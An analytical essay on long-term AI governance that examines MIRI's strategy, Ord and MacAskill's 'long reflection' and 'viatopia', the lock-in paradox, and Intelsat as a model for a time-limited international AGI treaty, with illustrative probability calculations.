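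MIRI expected that ending the danger would take a new technology, developed with an early AGI that did only a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. This AGI should have no more ability than the job required, since each extra ability would make it harder to align. Its builders would need to understand how it solved problems and have a big enough lead over competitors to spend time on safety. MIRI thought researchers could work towards this in 2017 by steering the field towards kinds of AI that people can understand.

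A later post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if everything turned out well, not a plan MIRI meant to carry out. The list is therefore little guide to the chances that someone following it would succeed. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions. It later rethought its strategy and scaled back its alignment research, and in 2024 it was hiring for communications and technical governance instead (MIRI 2024).

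MIRI did not name the technology that would end the danger. Anything that could stop every other company and government from building dangerous AI would give its owner enormous power, and the stable period would begin with that owner in charge. MIRI wanted the project to have "trustworthy command", but did not explain in the appeal how anyone could remove the commanders if they proved untrustworthy.

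### Centuries of thinking

Toby Ord proposed a similar order in *The Precipice*, quoted at length in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time debating what a good future would be, a period Ord and MacAskill call the long reflection, before acting on the answer.

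Low risk isn't enough if it never falls any further. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last about 100 centuries on average. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its current level each century, Ord calculates that humanity has about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe:

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

The chance stays so high because the risks add up to only 0.1, however many centuries pass. MacAskill gives the same condition for a regime that never falls. Some of the institutions that could protect humanity indefinitely could therefore also protect a dictator.

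*Long reflection*, an entry in the same forum's wiki, quotes Ord as saying the reflection might last "centuries (or more)". The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked MacAskill whether so much time might do harm, since if moral change is a random walk and people today have been lucky, another thousand years could undo that luck. MacAskill replied that good arguments influence what people believe, though he thinks this effect is weak.

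A slight tendency towards moral improvement takes a long time to have a reliable effect. Suppose each change in a society's morals has a 51% chance of being an improvement and a 49% chance of being an equal step backwards. After about a hundred changes, the society has only a 58% chance of being better than when it started. After ten thousand, the chance is about 98%. However, if propaganda or self-interest lowered the chance of each improvement to 49%, the same ten thousand changes would almost certainly leave the society worse off. The conditions under which people reflect therefore matter more than how long they reflect.

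The wiki entry also questions whether safety and reflection can be separate phases, because measures that reduce risk often close off options. For instance, a world government might prevent engineered plagues by watching everyone all the time, but people who knew this might be afraid to argue for a different kind of government.

### What viatopia adds

MacAskill calls the waystation he has in mind "viatopia". He was using the word by 2025, and wrote a January 2026 essay for Forethought explaining it. A society in viatopia doesn't yet know its destination, but it is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one. The long reflection would be one version of viatopia.

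MacAskill bases his account of what such a society needs on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would help a society whatever future its members preferred. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, including keeping options open, time to reflect, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

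MacAskill rejects utopianism, which means designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it, because its record is so poor. People in every generation have been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found obvious mistakes. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". The writer Kevin Kelly calls a similar idea "protopianism". MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, so people will need a way to prioritise them. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down so that people can become wiser.

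MacAskill's criticism of utopias is convincing. His case against piecemeal work is weaker, because his own list doesn't settle whether to go faster or slower either. Abundance and scientific knowledge are reasons to go faster, while low risk and time to reflect are reasons to go slower. MacAskill calls the list provisional, and until someone weights the items, an official could use it to defend either policy. The list is more useful for ruling policies out. For example, a policy that cured diseases sooner by giving one company permanent control of medicine would fail MacAskill's test, although someone focused only on urgent problems might accept it.

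### Open options and firm foundations

MacAskill's last condition is that the structures of viatopia "cannot be easily overturned". This conflicts with keeping options open, since one of the options is to remove those structures. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he called a similar problem the "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

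Some constitutions already do this. West Germany's founders wrote the Basic Law in 1949 as a temporary constitution. A two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament can change most of it, but no majority can abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Another article lets the German people replace the whole document with a new constitution. Germany kept the Basic Law when it reunited in 1990.

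Making every change harder is a crude way to protect such rules. Suppose that over a century a society faces seven honest attempts to correct its constitution and three attempts by a faction to seize power through it. Under an easy amendment rule, each correction has an 80% chance of passing and each power grab has a 50% chance. The society then makes 5.6 corrections on average but has a 12.5% chance of stopping all three grabs (0.5³). A strict rule lowers those chances of passing to 30% and 10%, which raises the chance of stopping all three grabs to 73% but reduces the average number of corrections to about two.

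A better rule would block grabs more often than corrections. Requiring a second vote after the next election, for example, would delay an honest reformer, while a faction may have lost its majority by then. If that rule let through 60% of the corrections and 10% of the grabs, the society would make about four corrections and still have a 73% chance of stopping every grab. These figures are invented, but designers of a waystation could study real amendment rules to find out which ones have this effect.

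In Finnveden and colleagues' terms, viatopia would sharply reduce uncertainty about how people make decisions but leave uncertainty about what they decide. They note that some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-run survival of liberal democracy. But procedures can indirectly settle results. If an official panel decides which arguments are "better", its values will probably win. A practical test is whether the people living under the arrangement could change it without permission from whoever enforces it. An AGI-enforced constitution without an amendment rule would fail this test, as would a benevolent dictator who promised to listen.

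Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that whoever builds superintelligence would be the enforcer by default. The project's leaders have to decide whose instructions the system follows, and the simplest answer is their own board's. If superintelligent workers soon did more than 99% of all economic work, that board could become something close to a world government, even if its members never planned it. The board would then decide whether to return any power to other people.

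MacAskill, who wrote that essay, suggests spreading control before then. Developers could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill's earlier book neglected such matters. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he argues that anyone who wants values to stay open should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity, instead of treating technology as decisive.

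In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that a powerful enforcer can be safe. A body strong enough to hold back competition for centuries while people deliberate could itself lock in society's values, and he expects this to happen much faster than it would through competition. His warning applies more strongly to a single world authority than to several governments that can each block a change, though they would decide more slowly in an emergency.

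### Can people steer a future that survives?

David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, accepts that the quality of the long-term future matters but doubts that people can do much to improve it. The likely causes of human extinction are fairly well known, and people can at least avoid creating them. If humanity survives, countless futures are possible, and an action that helps in one may do harm in another. Nobody knows how likely each future is, and there is little evidence that anyone has ever guided a complex civilisation over thousands of years.

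Suppose a project to prevent extinction has a 90% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm, while a project to improve the distant future has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. On average, the first is worth 80% of its possible benefit (0.9 − 0.1) and the second only 10%. The second project would need a possible benefit eight times as large to be equally worthwhile. Its possible benefit could be that large if most surviving futures would be much worse than the best one, but its average benefit falls to zero if the chance of helping is really 50%, with an equal chance of harm.

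One commenter, Tyler John, replied that people could build AI agents with well-understood, unchanging goals. If those agents became the most powerful force in the world, their makers could predict the long-term future from those goals. Manheim answered that this would require solving alignment, which most people already count as work against extinction. Even if the plan succeeded, it would show that people can steer the future by locking it in, which viatopia is supposed to prevent. Derek Shiller replied more modestly that technology may help people design institutions that keep pursuing their purposes for longer.

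Another reader, Nick Laing, cited the abolition of slavery and votes for women as deliberate changes that improved the future. Both did improve it, but the campaigners were mostly fighting existing wrongs, so these cases support piecemeal reform at least as well as they support planning for a distant condition.

Viatopia partly answers Manheim's objection because it requires less prediction. Preventing a coup, for example, is probably good in most futures, and anyone can check within a few years whether it worked. The answer is much weaker for MacAskill's more speculative proposals, such as rules about travel beyond the solar system. He says he expects many of his ideas to prove misguided or even harmful.

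### Who would agree to it?

Readers of Forethought's newsletter asked who "we" are when MacAskill writes about where society should go. One said that if people could discuss that productively, they would already have done so. Another doubted the public would want to slow down before companies made irreversible changes.

Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, separates two problems: getting people to accept a period of reflection, and getting them to act on its conclusions. Arel thinks the first is easier than it looks because most people are content once they have enough, and advanced AI could provide far more than enough. Arel cites leaders who signed principles in 2017 promising to develop AI for everyone's benefit as evidence that AI companies might help. This evidence is weak, since OpenAI and Google have both dropped more specific promises. Abundance might make the second problem harder,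 because contented people may have little interest in centuries of moral debate or in changing anything afterward.

Some people will reject the aim itself. MacAskill wants open-minded and "morally exploratory" values to guide the future, but a devout community may want to pass on its beliefs unchanged. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) complains that MacAskill and his allies presume to legislate for humanity, at least in part, without anyone's consent. He argues that making people take part in something they find repugnant causes indignation and then political resistance.

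A waystation can partly answer this objection by requiring less agreement. A religious community and a group of atheists will probably never agree on the best society, but both might accept a rule that, for now, neither may use AI to impose its views on the other. The more a proposal requires people to become reflective or open-minded, the less it can rely on this kind of support.

### If nothing keeps people in control

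A more pessimistic view is that no arrangement will keep people in charge for long. Gradual disempowerment is one reason, since countries that insist on human decisions may fall behind those that don't. Hanson also notes that companies and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly, and that software wears out even though people can copy it perfectly. He therefore doubts that AI will give anyone permanently stable values. He thinks that over the long run, competition may select whichever values spread best.

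MacAskill replies in *What We Owe the Future* that leaving everything to competition would favour the ideologies that build the strongest armies and suppress the rest. That is a good reason to want some limits on competition, but it doesn't show that the limits would hold. A bad arrangement might not last either, but that isn't comforting, because an economy run by AI could keep changing for ever without giving people their influence back.

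If this view is right, a planner should make fewer promises about the distant future and give people repeated chances to defend their position while they still have something to bargain with. Agreements with end dates are one way to do that.

### Agreements that end on purpose

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after, say, twenty years unless people renew them. If AI made society change much faster, the limit could be set in amount of computing instead of years. He thinks temporary rules would suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, including what rights AI systems should have.

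His main example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had a large technical lead in 1964, and its partners had little hope of building a rival. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the first agreement gave the United States about 60% of the votes, guaranteed that it would keep more than half, and let an American company, COMSAT, manage the system. Important decisions also needed some votes from other members. In return, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later.

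The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) set a timetable for keeping that promise. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The governments aimed to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until its replacement was ready, so Intelsat's satellites would not lose their legal basis if the talks ran late.

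The conference opened in February 1969 and delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, but the new agreement took effect only in February 1973, more than three years late. It limited the United States to 40% of the votes however much it used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and allowed regional satellite systems.

The United States gave up so much partly because everyone expected its lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms in 1964 because they thought they would be stronger later. The Americans accepted a later loss because they cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build. The United States also needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Britain had been in a much weaker position at Bretton Woods, where it needed American money.

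An AI leader's advantage might grow instead. If AI speeds up its own development, a country that is six months ahead when it signs an interim agreement could be unbeatable when the talks begin, and might see no reason to make concessions. AI also matters more to armies than communications satellites did, which makes governments less willing to share it. But US allies have more bargaining power now than they had over satellites, because the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

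Intelsat's second settlement wasn't permanent either. Its members privatised it in 2001 under pressure from competitors, leaving a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to protect orbital positions that the members regard as their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) lists positions the members have lost in recent years. In the latest case, the responsible national administration asked to cancel the position's registration four days before an amendment meant to protect such positions came into force. People who promise protection that starts on a future date should expect others to act before then.

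### A treaty on AI with an end date

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a rough draft of a treaty modelled on Intelsat. It would need political will somewhere between the levels in Greenblatt's Plans A and B. The United States and eight allies would found a joint project, and members would need permission to train the most powerful models outside it. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent agreement due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

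That date might matter little to a negotiator who cared only about surviving the next few years, but it could be the most important part of the treaty to one who wanted a waystation, in which no single country could dictate what came next.

Starting talks five years after AGI may be too late. Suppose the allies' bargaining power comes from making chips, and it halves each year after AGI as the project learns to manage without their chips. After five years, they would have only about 3% of it left (0.5⁵). The leading country could also delay the talks by disputing whether AGI had arrived. The allies should therefore ask for talks to start at an earlier and clearer point, such as when AI does half of the project's research, and try to finish them before AGI.

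The voting rules could let the United States remove the end date on its own. It would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and 10% would go to countries that kept the rules. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes, but companies would have no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the total, or about 67.5%. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

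The negotiators also have to decide what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms simply continue, as Intelsat's did, the country that benefits from them has a reason to stall. If every limit lapses, members may start racing each other again. A third option is to let the project keep using its existing models but bar it from training stronger ones until members agree. The leader would then have a reason to negotiate, and nobody would gain a sudden chance to race.

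| Choice during the window | To get through the dangerous years | To reach a waystation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Build them wherever is quickest | Put half outside the United States, with shutdown switches for all founders |
| Stored model weights | Keep them at the most secure site | Split them so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them |
| Chip production | Buy from the best supplier | Keep essential factories in several countries |
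| Permanent agreement | Negotiate once the danger has passed | Negotiate while the leader still needs its partners |

*How the aim of a lasting condition could change choices about a joint AGI project. The first two waystation choices come from Forethought's plan.*

The waystation choices involve more governments, which slows decisions and increases the number of people who could leak secrets. Either effect could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the faster project has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 20% chance of leading to a real renegotiation, while the slower one has chances of 88% and 60%. If a future controlled by one country were worth half as much as a renegotiated one, the slower project would be clearly better, with an expected value of 0.70 against 0.54. If it were worth more than about 95% as much, the faster project would be better. Two people could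 therefore agree on all these probabilities and still prefer different treaties, because they disagree about how bad it would be for one country to stay in charge.
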